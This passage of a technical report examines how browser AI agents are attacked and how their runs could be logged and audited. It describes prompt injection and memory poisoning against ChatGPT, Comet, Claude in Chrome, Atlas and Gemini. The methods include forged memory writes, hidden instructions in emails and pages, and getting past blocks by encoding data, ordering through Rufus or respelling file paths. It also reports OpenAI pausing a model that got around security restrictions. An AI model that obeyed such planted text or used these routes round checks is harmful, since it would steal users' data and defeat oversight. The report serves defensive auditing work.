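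If text on a web page led the planner to change the plan, the two copies will match, because the model wrote the new step itself. The auditor then has to look at what the model read just before writing it.

### Memories planted in one session and used in another

Memory poisoning means placing false information or instructions in an agent's stored memory, where they can influence its actions days or weeks later. Suppose a fake guest review leads an agent to save the note "User prefers Hotel C when in York." A month later, the agent books Hotel C for another trip without revisiting the review page. Even a complete record of the second run would contain only the note, not the fake review that led to it.

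Patlan and some of the same colleagues had already demonstrated this kind of attack on ElizaOS, a platform for financial agents. They planted instructions in a conversation history that the agent shared between users. When the agent later retrieved that history for another user, it followed the instructions and redirected a cryptocurrency transfer to the attacker's wallet.

In October 2025, the browser security company LayerX described a flaw that let a website write to ChatGPT's memory, which stores details about a user for future chats. The attack used cross-site request forgery, an old technique in which a malicious page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The browser attaches the visitor's login details, so the other site accepts the request as genuine. In this attack, the request added hidden instructions to memory, and ChatGPT took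 them into account the next time the user asked it something.

SC Media quotes LayerX's head of security research, Michelle Levy, on the danger of "a standard CSRF chained to a memory write" (CSRF stands for cross-site request forgery). The forged request runs once, but the memory it writes remains in the user's account across browsers and devices. In LayerX's demonstration, a user asked ChatGPT for a program and received code that would also download something from the attacker's server. ChatGPT added a warning, but LayerX considered it easy to overlook.

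The flaw affected ChatGPT users in any browser. LayerX considered OpenAI's Atlas browser especially exposed because it kept users logged in to ChatGPT by default and blocked few malicious pages. In LayerX's test of 103 malicious pages, Atlas stopped 5.8 percent, Chrome 47 percent and Edge 53 percent. The test measured how easily a user could reach a malicious page, not how often the memory attack worked. LayerX sells browser protection, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. It reported the flaw to OpenAI and withheld the details that would let others repeat the attack.

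When Atlas launched a few days earlier, Fortune (2025) reported that its safeguards included a "Watch Mode" to keep users alert while the agent works on sensitive sites, according to OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey. Watching the agent would not have helped with the forged request, which did not need an agent to be running. A record of the later chat would show at most that ChatGPT had used a strange memory. To find the cause, an auditor would need a record of how the memory was written, including when it happened and which website triggered the request. Probably only OpenAI's servers would hold that record.

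Browser history can also act as an agent's memory. In *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, describes an attack called "HistoryFixing", in which one click by the user or the agent lets an attacker add invented entries to the browser's history. The agent later accepts these entries as facts about the user, and they remain until someone clears the history. In demonstrations, an agent using Gemini deleted working servers from a victim's Amazon cloud account, and Atlas gave the attacker access to a private code repository.

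Tenable (2025), another security company, reported a related problem in Gemini to Google in April 2025, more than a year before Zenity published. It found that an attacker could plant instructions in a person's search history. Gemini consulted that history when answering and could then leak saved personal details or the person's location. Google withdrew the vulnerable version of the model and continued to strengthen the feature.

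An ordinary history list is little use for investigating such attacks, because an invented visit looks the same as a real one. A record of each entry's creation, including the page that created it, would be useful, but browsers would have to keep it separately from the list the user sees.

### A link that Comet treated as the user's request

In October 2025, LayerX disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser. Perplexity lets a web address contain a question for its assistant. LayerX found that an attacker could write instructions into such an address, and that a setting in the address could make the assistant consult its memory instead of searching the web. Anyone who clicked the link unknowingly gave Comet the attacker's instructions.

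Comet's memory and connected accounts could hold emails, calendar entries and contacts. Security Boulevard's *Report Details Security Weakness in Comet AI Browser from Perplexity* (2025) gives the example of an email the user had earlier asked Comet to rewrite. In LayerX's tests, the assistant collected this kind of material, encoded it and sent it to a server the researchers controlled. Simple encoding was enough to get past Perplexity's check for sensitive data leaving the browser. An auditor who searched the outgoing traffic for readable email text would also have missed the theft.

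The attack needed no malicious page content, so saved pages would not have revealed the cause. The attacker's words entered the context as p, the part reserved for the user's prompt. If the log labelled everything in p as "user", an auditor might conclude that the victim had asked for the data to be sent. The full web address and a record that the request came from a link, not the keyboard, would have revealed the cause. A list of the memories the assistant consulted would also have helped the victim work out what had been taken.

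LayerX reported the problem on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could find no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". According to *CometJacking* (Hake, 2025), Perplexity later told TIME that it had found the problem independently and patched it. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Perplexity recognised the flaw only after rejecting LayerX's report.

### Instructions in pages, emails and invitations

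Retrieved content gives an attacker the easiest access, because anyone can send an email or comment on a public post. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the security firm's tests before Comet's launch. In one, the attacker wrote on a page that its text was split into fragments and that the agent had to collect them all to write a summary. The address of the first fragment redirected to the user's Gmail. The agent then sent the mailbox's contents to the attacker's server as if it were assembling the page.

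The page as the agent read it would have revealed the cause here, because it contained the false instructions. The auditor would also need a record of the redirect. With only a log of requested addresses, they would see a visit to the attacker's first fragment but not how Gmail became involved.

In August 2026, Zenity presented a larger set of attacks at the Black Hat security conference, targeting Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam to all your WhatsApp* puts the total at more than 20 security issues and reports that the researchers considered Atlas the best protected of the tools they tested.

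In the attack on Claude in Chrome, the user asked for a summary of recent emails, one of which contained instructions that a human reader could not see. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, the agent ran code that copied the inbox and could share the victim's Google Drive files with the attacker. It could also watch for login codes and forward them to the attacker, who could then take over other accounts. Zenity says the attack worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting.

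To trace this attack, an auditor would need the email text as the model received it, because the email looked harmless on the screen. A record of the code the agent ran would show how the files left, but not why the agent ran that code.

In one attack on Atlas, the user asked the agent to sign up for a newsletter through a post on X. A comment under the post led the agent to a page with hidden instructions, and the agent then messaged all of the user's WhatsApp contacts, inviting them to sign up too. Zenity's researchers call the technique "intent collision" because it mixes the attacker's instructions with something the user asked for. They also exploited filters that, according to Gulf News, only looked for threats in English. Searching old logs for suspicious English phrases would likewise miss instructions in other languages.

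The other attack on Atlas ended in a purchase. The agent put a tablet in the victim's Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. Atlas blocked the agent from placing the order, so it asked Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place it, and Rufus did. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* distinguishes between Atlas's "soft classifiers", which estimate whether something is dangerous, and "hard boundaries", which ordinary software enforces. The hard boundary kept the agent from using the purchase button but didn't prevent it from ordering through Rufus. A reviewer looking for clicks on "Place order" would have found none, although the run included the agent's message to Rufus.

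Both Atlas attacks came from the comment and any page it led to. The attacker could delete either afterwards, so an auditor would need copies saved when the agent read them.

In Comet's case, the user asked the agent to accept a calendar invitation, and hidden text sent the agent to another site with further instructions. The agent then read files on the user's computer and sent them to the attacker. It could also use an unlocked 1Password extension to take over the user's password manager. In a March 2026 release, Zenity said that the agent took the files "while still returning the expected response to the user". The user would have seen an accepted invitation and had no reason to investigate.

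### How the companies responded

Perplexity blocked the agent's access to local files after Zenity's report. Zenity then got around the block twice by writing the file addresses in different forms, and reported that too. Blocking a list of known addresses stops the attack already described, but may miss another spelling of the same address.

CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that Zenity told all five companies before publishing, and that some issued fixes while others considered the behaviour intended. Anthropic received the Claude reports in December 2025 and January 2026 and classed them as "informative", a label companies commonly use for reports they don't plan to act on immediately. OpenAI received the Atlas report in January and acknowledged it.

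SecurityWeek described both sets of findings as unpatched in August. OpenAI said, according to Gulf News, that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in 2026 and extended them to browsing in the newer ChatGPT app. Both accounts can be true if the updates made such attacks harder without blocking the route Zenity used. Atlas has been closed since 9 August, so the only way to find out whether ChatGPT app users are safe from the attack is to repeat it on that app.

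OpenAI says prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). By then it had retrained the model behind Atlas's agent, after its own automated testing found a new class of attacks. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury told CTech that "this is not a bug we can patch away". He sells a competing remedy, and his company announced $125 million in new funding that same week, but OpenAI agrees with him on this point.

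The demonstrations show that the attacks were possible, but they don't include success rates, so a reader can't tell how many attempts an attack took. They also don't measure how often criminals try the same attacks.

### Which record would reveal the cause

For each case, the table shows which record would have led an auditor to the cause. The last column lists evidence that could have looked normal even in a careful review.

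| Case | What the attacker supplied or changed | Record that would reveal the cause | Evidence that could look normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan injection, Agent-E | The stored plan | The plan as the model wrote it, beside the plan sent at the next call | The user's request and every page |
| Memory injection, Browser-use | The stored history | The notes as the model wrote them, beside those sent at the next call | The user's request and every page |
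| ChatGPT memory flaw | A saved memory | The write to memory, with the site that triggered it | The pages read in the later session |
| HistoryFixing | Entries in the browser history | The creation of each entry, with the page responsible | The history list |
| Comet link | The request itself | The full address, marked as coming from a link | Every page |
| Comet audit | A web page | The page as read, with redirects | The user's request for a summary |
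| Claude in Chrome | An email | The email text as the model received it | The email on the screen |
| Atlas, WhatsApp and Amazon | A comment and any page it led to | Copies of both, saved when the agent read them | The user's request and the original post |
| Comet calendar invitation | An invitation and a second page | Both, as the model received them | The agent's reply to the user |

An auditor who could choose only one record would learn the most from the pages as the agent read them, including emails and invitations. But those pages would not explain the edited plan, the forged memory or the Comet link. The change of plan matters even when a page caused it, because it shows the step at which the agent began to work for someone else. Without a record of that change, an auditor may have to search forty pages for the sentence that caused it.

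Records can carry an attack. Tenable showed this with Gemini Cloud Assist, a Google tool that summarizes cloud service logs. The researchers put instructions in a field where a visitor's browser normally puts its name and version. The cloud service copied the field into its log, and the instructions reached Gemini when the victim asked for a summary. A saved copy of a malicious hotel review poses the same risk to any AI model an auditor uses to read it.

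## What must be recorded to reconstruct a run?

To reconstruct a run, a log has to show what the model received at every step, what it wrote and what the software then did in the browser. Investigators can't know in advance which of these records they will need, because an edited plan, a forged memory and a redirect each leave traces in a different one.

### A log entry for one step

The ordinary code around the model should write this log, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call this code the harness. They propose that it add a record whenever it moves material, for instance when the agent reads a page, shortens its history, saves a memory or clicks, and that it keep these records in a store the agent cannot modify.

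The table applies this idea to the third step of the invented hotel search, where the agent sees nine hotels with a parking symbol and opens the page for Hotel A.

| Field | Entry for step 3 (invented values) |
|---|---|
| Run, step and times | Run 5512, step 3. Page captured 14:02:11, model's reply 14:02:14, click 14:02:15, new page captured 14:02:17 |
| Model and prompt version | Exact model version from the vendor's reply, system prompt version 12, temperature 0.7, no seed |
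| Input exactly as the model received it | Complete text and screenshot in a separate file, with a hash of each |
| Provenance labels | Request: user. Standing instructions: developer. Hotel list: hotels.example. Advertisement: ads.example. Earlier notes: agent, after reading hotels.example |
| Plan before | Search: done. Filter: under way. Compare, report: to do |
| Plan after | Search, filter: done. Compare: under way. Report: to do |
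| Notes written | "Cheapest: Hotel A £89, Hotel B £104. Parking fees unknown." |
| Notes or history deleted | The page from step 2 with 48 hotels (copy in the file for step 2) |
| Proposed action | Click element 17, "Hotel A" |
| Result of any check | Same website, so allowed without confirmation |
| Action carried out | Click on element 17, a link to hotels.example/hotel-a |
| Resulting page state | Address, page text and screenshot of Hotel A's page |
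| Hash of the previous entry | 8e1f… |

With this entry, a reviewer could look up the nine hotels that were no longer in the agent's context by the fourth step. The reviewer could also check that £89 and £104 were the two lowest prices and that the list gave no parking fees.

The entry includes several timestamps because a page can change between the capture and the click. Existing logs often have no timestamps. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which a program checked recorded agent runs against rules about sequences of events. The recordings rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, and the program wrongly flagged 29.3 percent of the harmless runs.

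The model version matters because a vendor can change a model without changing the name that developers use for it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend reporting the exact version along with settings such as the temperature and the random seed. The temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the seed is the number that starts the sequence of random choices. They also want developers to keep the inputs and outputs of every other component, such as filters and the code that interprets the model's replies.

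The proposed action and the action carried out need separate fields because software can block a click, or the click can hit the wrong element. A label such as "Element 17" can't be traced to a link once the page has closed, so the entry should include the link's text and address. If a second model checked the action, an auditor needs that model's prompt and answer as well as its verdict. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) calls for the same records for automatic graders in agent tests.

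Page captures can still miss relevant facts. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record the state of a tool before, during and after the agent uses it, including the contents of a shopping basket. They note that browser snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. On a hotel site, a login from an earlier session could likewise explain why the agent saw a members' price that the auditor can't find.

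### Labelling where each piece of text came from

A provenance label records where a piece of context came from, such as the user, a named website or the agent itself. As the Comet link attack showed, the software has to attach the label when the context arrives, while it can still distinguish a request the user typed from one supplied by a link.

The record can't rely on text that describes its own origin, because an attacker can write that too. In the study of recorded runs that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one planted line made a simple provenance check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking each tool result to the call that produced it fixed this.

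A website's address is a rather coarse label. Hotel A's description and its 40 guest reviews have the same origin (the scheme, host and port that browsers use to separate websites), even though the hotel wrote the description and strangers wrote the reviews. If the label also recorded which part of the page the text came from, an auditor who suspected an injected instruction could go straight to the reviews.

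Labels are harder to maintain once the agent starts rewriting what it has read. When it writes the note "Hotel A £89", the software can record which pages were in the context but not which of them the model used, so the note's label can list only possible sources. Some systems give a summary the lowest trust level of anything that went into it. One untrusted review then makes the whole summary untrusted, and after a few steps on the open web, nearly everything the agent has written is labeled untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

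When an agent's memory system merges entries, it can keep a claim but lose the limits on how the agent should use it. Shah and Kathrotia describe a benchmark in which this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. For example, a guest's remark that Hotel C is the best in York could be stored as a fact about York hotels. Storing a label with each memory to record its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

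### Why screenshots and action lists are not enough

An auditor needs the screenshots if the model worked from images, because they can't be taken later. But a screenshot of the nine hotels wouldn't show the agent's plan, its note that parking fees were unknown, or any hidden text on the page.

A list of actions takes up much less space but leaves out even more of the run. For the hotel search, it would be: submit the search, tick "Parking", open Hotel A, reply. The list would be the same if hidden text in the search results had told the agent to open Hotel A. It also wouldn't show why the agent never opened Hotel B.

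Shah and Kathrotia tested how much the missing information matters. They built 240 multi-step runs, half harmless and half with a deliberate fault. There were 20 runs for each of six types of fault, including injected instructions with a forged source, user constraints lost in compaction, and reuse of an old approval. They compared what an auditor could detect from three kinds of log.

| Log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the exact step |
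|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard tracing in the OpenTelemetry style | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Full record of every transfer | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Removing the fields that link each piece of text to its source reduced the share of faults traced to the exact step from 98.3 to 48.3 percent. Removing the record of what changed when the agent rewrote its history reduced it from 98.3 to 83.3 percent.

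The researchers designed the full log and also chose the faults, which closely match the log's fields. Its near-perfect score therefore does not show how many real failures such a log would explain, and the runs did not involve live websites. The low scores are more informative. A log of tool calls was enough to detect only 20 of the 120 faulty runs, because it lacked the evidence for most of the other faults.

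### Keeping both versions after compaction

After compaction, the model works from the shortened history, so an auditor needs that text to explain the agent's later actions and the original to see what was left out. If "under £120 in total" became "under £120", the agent might book a room at £115 and pay another £18 for parking. An auditor with only the shortened history would conclude that the agent had followed its instructions, while one with only the original would not know why it had ignored them.

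This kind of loss seems to be common. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test suite called ConPACT, on which compaction methods preserved an average of 17 percent of the user's constraints. Extracting the constraints in a separate pass and pinning them in the context preserved most of them.

Ordinary code can compare some details in the two versions, such as whether the same hotel names and prices appear in both. Paraphrased constraints are harder to check, because "keep it below £120 with everything included" means the same as the original but shares few of its words. In the experiment with 240 runs, checks that used no model detected 91.7 percent of the faults. The only faults they missed were paraphrased constraints that had been dropped without the loss of a name or number. Detecting most of those required a model, and a model that reads untrusted text can itself follow an injected instruction.

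The log also needs an entry for deletions that leave no summary behind. SuperBrowser trims the context before each model call and adds a note to its ledger when it empties old messages. Mostafa and Saha describe files for steps, facts and notes that the software only adds to, but it rewrites the ledger file, which includes the plan, at every update. Unless the other files happen to include the earlier plan, an auditor can't compare the plan before a step with the plan after it.

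If the vendor encrypts the compacted history, the developer can log only the original in readable form.

### Making later changes visible

A developer whose agent has caused harm has a motive to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash under SHA-256, a widely used hash function.

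Let r_i be the i-th log entry, H the hash function and || the operation of joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain is

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || r_i)

Each hash therefore depends on its own entry and every entry before it. The chain needs a starting value h_0, and the working example in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the fixed word "GENESIS".

Suppose the developer removes "Parking fees unknown" from the third entry of the hotel log. The auditor recalculates h_3 from the edited entry and gets a different value from the one in the file. In the working example, a short program does this for the whole log and reports the position of the first mismatch.

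A more careful developer would edit the entry, recalculate h_3 and h_4, and replace both in the file, making the chain consistent again. To detect this, someone outside the developer's control has to hold a copy of the latest hash, h_4, made before the edit. The auditor compares that copy with the h_4 in the file and finds that they differ. The mismatch shows that the log has changed, but not which entry, unless the outsider also holds earlier hashes.

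*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on AI-controlled robots, discusses how often to send the hash out. If a developer sends it every 20 steps, someone could rewrite up to 19 recent entries before the next hash goes out. The paper suggests sending it after every privileged action in high-risk uses, and at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator. For a browser agent, the equivalent would be sending the hash after each payment, message or account change.

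The chain can't establish that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If faulty code recorded that the agent had opened Hotel B's page, the chain would protect that false entry too. It also wouldn't reveal an event that the software never logged, such as the message to Amazon's shopping assistant in the Atlas attack. Shah and Kathrotia assume that the harness is honest, and they acknowledge that attackers could still steer an agent towards an activity the log doesn't cover or flood the log with events. An auditor can look for omissions by comparing the log with records that other companies keep. For example, if the vendor charged for 41 model calls and the log contains 40, one is missing.

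Most developers don't use hash chains. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) observes that the mainstream tools for tracing agents are designed for a cooperative operator. They are meant to help developers find bugs, and developers have no reason to deceive themselves about those.

An operator can delete personal data and still verify the chain if the chain covers hashes of the data instead of the data itself. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, does this for sensitive content, which helps where the law requires deletion. After the operator erases an old page or message, the auditor can still confirm that the entry existed and that nobody altered it, but can no longer read the content.

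### How much space this takes

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one step takes 0.5 MB and a run has 40 steps. A service with a million runs a day would then store

40 × 0.5 MB = 20 MB per run

1,000,000 × 20 MB = 20 TB per day

Over a year, that comes to about 7,300 TB. Most of it would be images. The 10,000 new tokens in each step of the earlier reading example are about 40 KB of plain text, so the text of a 40-step run is about 1.6 MB. Labels and hashes add almost nothing, since Shah and Kathrotia measured an average of 524 bytes per record. They put a thousand full screenshots at hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes, which is consistent with 0.5 MB a step.

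These figures assume that the software stores each piece of text once. If it saved the full input at every step, the 2.2 million tokens of the long SuperBrowser run would take up nearly 9 MB. A developer can avoid this by storing each page under its hash and listing, in order, the hashes that made up each input.

The options below use the same million runs. The 1 percent sample and the 2 percent of flagged runs are also illustrative.

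| What the developer keeps | Storage per day | What an auditor has if one user complains |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20 TB | The full run |
| A random 1 percent of runs | 0.2 TB | The full run, with a 1 percent chance |
| Only the 2 percent of runs that a monitor flags | 0.4 TB | The full run, if the monitor flagged it |
| Text of every run, screenshots of flagged runs | About 2 TB | All the text, and perhaps the images |

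Random sampling is good for estimating how common a problem is. If an attack affects 100 runs, the chance that at least one of them is in a 1 percent sample is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent

But sampling is nearly useless to the one customer whose agent booked the wrong hotel, since the developer has almost certainly discarded that run.

Keeping only flagged runs saves nearly as much space and is more likely to preserve the runs with problems, provided the monitor detects them. It would probably not flag the hotel search, in which every action was reasonable and the only fault was a missing comparison. The software also has to keep the full detail of every run until the monitor has checked it, because a flag at step 30 is of little use if steps 1 to 29 have already been deleted.

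The monitor may miss the run in which an agent saves a poisoned memory and flag only a later run that uses it. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend keeping a memory's source for as long as the memory exists.

Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation needs more time. They would also keep logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can make purchases through a user's accounts. I think keeping logs this way is better than relying on a monitor alone, because a customer may notice a problem that the monitor missed. For most browser agents, the text of every run seems worth keeping for at least a few weeks. The text takes up less than a tenth of the space of full capture and contains most of what an auditor needs, except where the model worked mainly from screenshots.

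### What existing tools keep

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a work log that details each step in the tab while Chrome's agent works, so that the user can pause the agent or take over. An illustration in the post lists the steps the agent took to search for T-shirts and put them in a basket.

Chrome History also applies an agent-action label to background pages that the agent opened, according to *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026). This would help someone tell whether they or the agent had opened an unfamiliar website in their history. The label doesn't show what the agent read on the page, which may have changed since the visit.

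Berschadski writes that the agent records its "exact logic" in the work log, a strong claim for a display that people are meant to follow live. Neither post mentions saving the model's input or earlier versions of the plan. Chrome also has a second model that can reject the agent's proposed actions. A record of those rejections could show an auditor where an attack began, but the posts don't mention whether the work log includes them.

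Browser Use's *Output Format* lists methods for retrieving the addresses the agent visited, its screenshots, its actions with their parameters, the content it extracted, its errors and its written reasoning. A copy of the source code on Glama, which may be older than the current version, shows that Browser Use also records the start and end time of each step. None of the listed methods returns the full input the model received. A separate setting saves the conversation with the model, but it is off by default.

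In that version, a developer can add a planner, but a saved step has no field for the plan, and the agent's state holds only the latest plan. A faster mode also drops the reasoning, the next goal and the judgement of the last action, leaving just the memory and the action. The software saves the history as a JSON text file without a hash chain, and anyone with access to the file could edit it.

The history also has a field for whether the run succeeded, but this is the agent's own assessment. Browser Use advises developers to verify important results, such as a completed purchase, in the system where they should have taken effect. For a hotel booking, that means checking with the hotel.

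OpenTelemetry is an open standard that many companies use to record what their software does. It represents each operation, such as one call to a model, as a "span" with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines names for the details of a model call, so that different tools can read the same log. These details include the model the developer requested, the model that produced the response, the temperature, the seed and the number of tokens.

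Under the conventions, logging tools should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because this material is often large and sensitive. Developers must opt in to record it, and also to record the arguments and results of tool calls. A default log of the hotel search could therefore show that the model received 10,000 tokens and called a tool named "click", but not the page or the link it clicked.

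For live services with sensitive data or a lot of traffic, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the span. This is sensible because the people who monitor the service's speed don't need to read its users' emails. But the document still lists a common format for these references as a to-do, so an auditor may need to learn each developer's method. The conventions, which OpenTelemetry has moved to their own repository, have the status "Development", so their details may change.

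| Field | Chrome's work log and history | Browser-use's saved history | OpenTelemetry conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's exact input | Not mentioned | Not included | Only if the developer opts in |
| Source of each text | Tag on background pages the agent opened | Address of each page | Role of each message, such as "user" or "tool", if the developer opts in |
| Plan before and after | Not mentioned | No separate field | No separate field |
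| Actions | A description of each step | Yes, with parameters | Tool name, with arguments only if the developer opts in |
| Hash chain | Not mentioned | No | No |

A developer who opted in to all of OpenTelemetry's content fields would have a good basis for an audit log. The plan and notes would be somewhere in the messages, and the developer could add fields for the labels and hashes.

### Why a replay is not a reproduction

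With a complete log, an auditor can read through a run again in its original order. Running the agent again is a different matter, because it may do something else. The model picks its words partly at random, and a fixed seed only makes the same result "more likely", as OpenTelemetry puts it. Even small differences accumulate over a long run. If each step had a 95 percent chance of matching the original, the chance that all 40 would match is

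0.95^40 ≈ 13 percent

Websites also change. By the time of the second run, Hotel A may be full, and the site may have deleted the review that misled the agent. Browser Use's guidance on saving a working script for later runs accounts for this by requiring the script to fetch the page again each time. The script also records the time of each fetch and a hash of what came back. Different hashes from two runs show that the page has changed, but not how. Some actions aren't safe to repeat, since a second run could make a second booking.

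OpenAI ran into these limits when it tested new safeguards for a model designed to work on its own for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how the company paused internal use after the model got around security restrictions. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with a monitor that reviewed the whole run. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and that those they missed were all of low severity.

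OpenAI adds in a footnote that the model would not necessarily misbehave in the same way each time, because of randomness and because the replay could not perfectly match the original environment. If the model behaves well in a replay, the safeguards may have had nothing to catch. To tell whether the safeguards worked or the model just didn't misbehave, a tester has to repeat each situation many times and report how often the model attempted the harmful action and how often the safeguards stopped it, but OpenAI gives neither number.

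To test the effect of one suspicious sentence, an auditor can avoid some of these problems by rerunning a single step many times from the saved input, with and without the sentence. If the model opened Hotel A in 18 of 20 attempts with the sentence and in 4 of 20 without it, that would be good evidence that the sentence mattered, though not proof that it decided the original run. The method doesn't extend far beyond one step. If the model clicks on Hotel B in a rerun, the log doesn't contain the next page, because the agent never opened it in the original run.

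Even the saved input may not include everything that influenced the model. To save time, a server can keep calculations from earlier text and reuse them at the next call. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of models with public weights. In that study, the server kept these calculations after the agent had abandoned a line of work and deleted it from the conversation. The kept calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the deleted text was no longer in the request. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly where a server keeps a session open between calls. They recommend logging the server's session and cache identifiers, or noting that the vendor doesn't reveal them.

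## What can be checked automatically before an action is carried out?

Preventing a bad purchase requires a check between the model's reply and the click, because a log can only explain the purchase afterwards. Parker described a set of such checks for Chrome's agent in December 2025. Google calls the agent auto browse and launched it on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026).

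The model that plans the agent's actions reads web pages, which Parker says makes it "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection. Google trains the model on known attacks and uses techniques that steer it to follow the user's instructions over anything on a page. The checks exist because this training will sometimes fail.

### Chrome's checks, in the order an action meets them

Suppose the agent in the hotel search proposes to go from the booking site to Hotel A's own website. The new site has a different origin, so Chrome first checks whether it is relevant to the task. Chrome's design keeps two lists of origins for each session. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and it may also click and type on read-writable ones. The booking site would be read-writable, a map might be read-only, and the user's bank would be on neither list.

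Many pages contain frames, which display material such as an advertisement from another website inside the page. If a frame's origin is on neither list, Chrome withholds the frame's content from the model.

The planner can't add an origin to the lists by itself. A separate gating function, which receives no untrusted web content, must approve each one, even when a page redirects the browser without the agent's involvement. Ordinary code also checks any address the model composes and allows only known public ones. Otherwise an injected instruction could make the agent open an address ending in the user's phone number, and that request alone would send the number to the site's owner.

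These limits restrict where a misled agent can do damage, even if the attack goes undetected. But they depend on how well Chrome judges relevance, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) point out in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that it is unclear how Chrome makes that judgement or how well the judgement withstands malicious input. Chrome's first version was also simpler than the design, tracking only the read-writable origins, because Google wanted to learn how the limits affected real tasks.

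While the planner works on its next action, a classifier scans the page for prompt injection. If it classifies some text as deliberately targeting the model, Chrome blocks actions based on that text. Parker acknowledges that the classifier can't flag everything.

Google (2026) gives similar advice to developers of other agents that use WebMCP, which lets websites offer agents functions such as "search hotels" directly. It recommends scanning a function's description before the agent uses it, then scanning the result and replacing it with an error if it contains an injection. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* explains that even a trustworthy website's function can return a malicious result, because the result may include reviews or comments by strangers.

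After the planner proposes an action, a second model built with Gemini, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, decides whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so text in a hotel review can't reach it directly. During a hotel search, it should approve a click on "Reserve" and veto an attempt to open the user's email. After a veto, the planner gets feedback and tries again, and it can return control to the user if its proposals keep failing.

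The critic makes a similar judgement to Agent-E's planner, which compared each step with the request. Injections with a plausible reason for every step got past that planner about half the time. The critic also needs to know what the user really asked for. If a malicious link supplied the request, as in the attack on Comet, the critic would probably compare the action with the attacker's goal and find a match.

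The last check is user confirmation. Ordinary code compares addresses with a list of sensitive sites and asks the user before the agent opens a banking or medical site. Chrome also asks before it signs in with Google Password Manager, and the model never has direct access to stored passwords. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause". Looking up an address is dependable, but recognising that a "Continue" button completes a purchase takes judgement, which can fail.

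### What has shipped since

In August 2026, Berschadski described the critic as part of auto browse and gave contracts, financial transactions and mass emails as examples of actions that need approval. He also wrote that Chrome was limiting the agent to origins strictly relevant to its task, but did not mention a separate read-only list. Business customers can apply their existing rules to the agent, so it can't open or export data that the employee isn't allowed to open or export.

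An undated copy of a settings file from Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, turns on checks on navigation between origins and prompts before sensitive sites by default. Settings that would require confirmation for each new origin are off. Frames from other websites can be hidden in screenshots, but only with a screenshot method that is off by default. Google can override these defaults for groups of users, so the file is weak evidence of what any particular user has.

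The published evidence therefore indicates that Chrome has the critic, some limits on navigation and the confirmations, but it does not show whether Google has added the read-only list.

Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the company tests auto browse on an imitation of the web with thousands of simulated sites. A local server supplies the imitation pages under the real addresses, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently. Engineers can then plant instructions in a page's text, images, screen-reader labels or WebMCP functions. Parker says engineers can use the success rate of these attacks to judge whether a change to Chrome has helped, but he doesn't give the rate.

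Outside tests give only a rough idea of how well the checks work. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that Zenity's researchers had difficulty getting Chrome's agent to open a malicious address but eventually succeeded. Google patched all the flaws they reported. SC Media considered Chrome the only one of the five products to come out well, but Gulf News reported that the researchers thought Atlas was the best protected.

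### What fails when websites are not kept apart

Chrome's origin lists extend the same-origin policy, a browser rule that prevents a script on one website from reading another website's pages. Two pages have the same origin only if their scheme, host and port all match, so the http and https versions of one page have different origins.

The policy restricts scripts, but an agent can get around it without running one, because it reads both pages into the same context and can type what it read on the first into a form on the second. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore proposes treating each website as a separate trust zone, isolated from the others and from the agent's conversation history.

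Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. They built test pages on two domains and asked each agent to summarize them, answer questions about them and type into them. They tested Atlas with and without its agent mode.

| Browser | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types into a page at the user's request |
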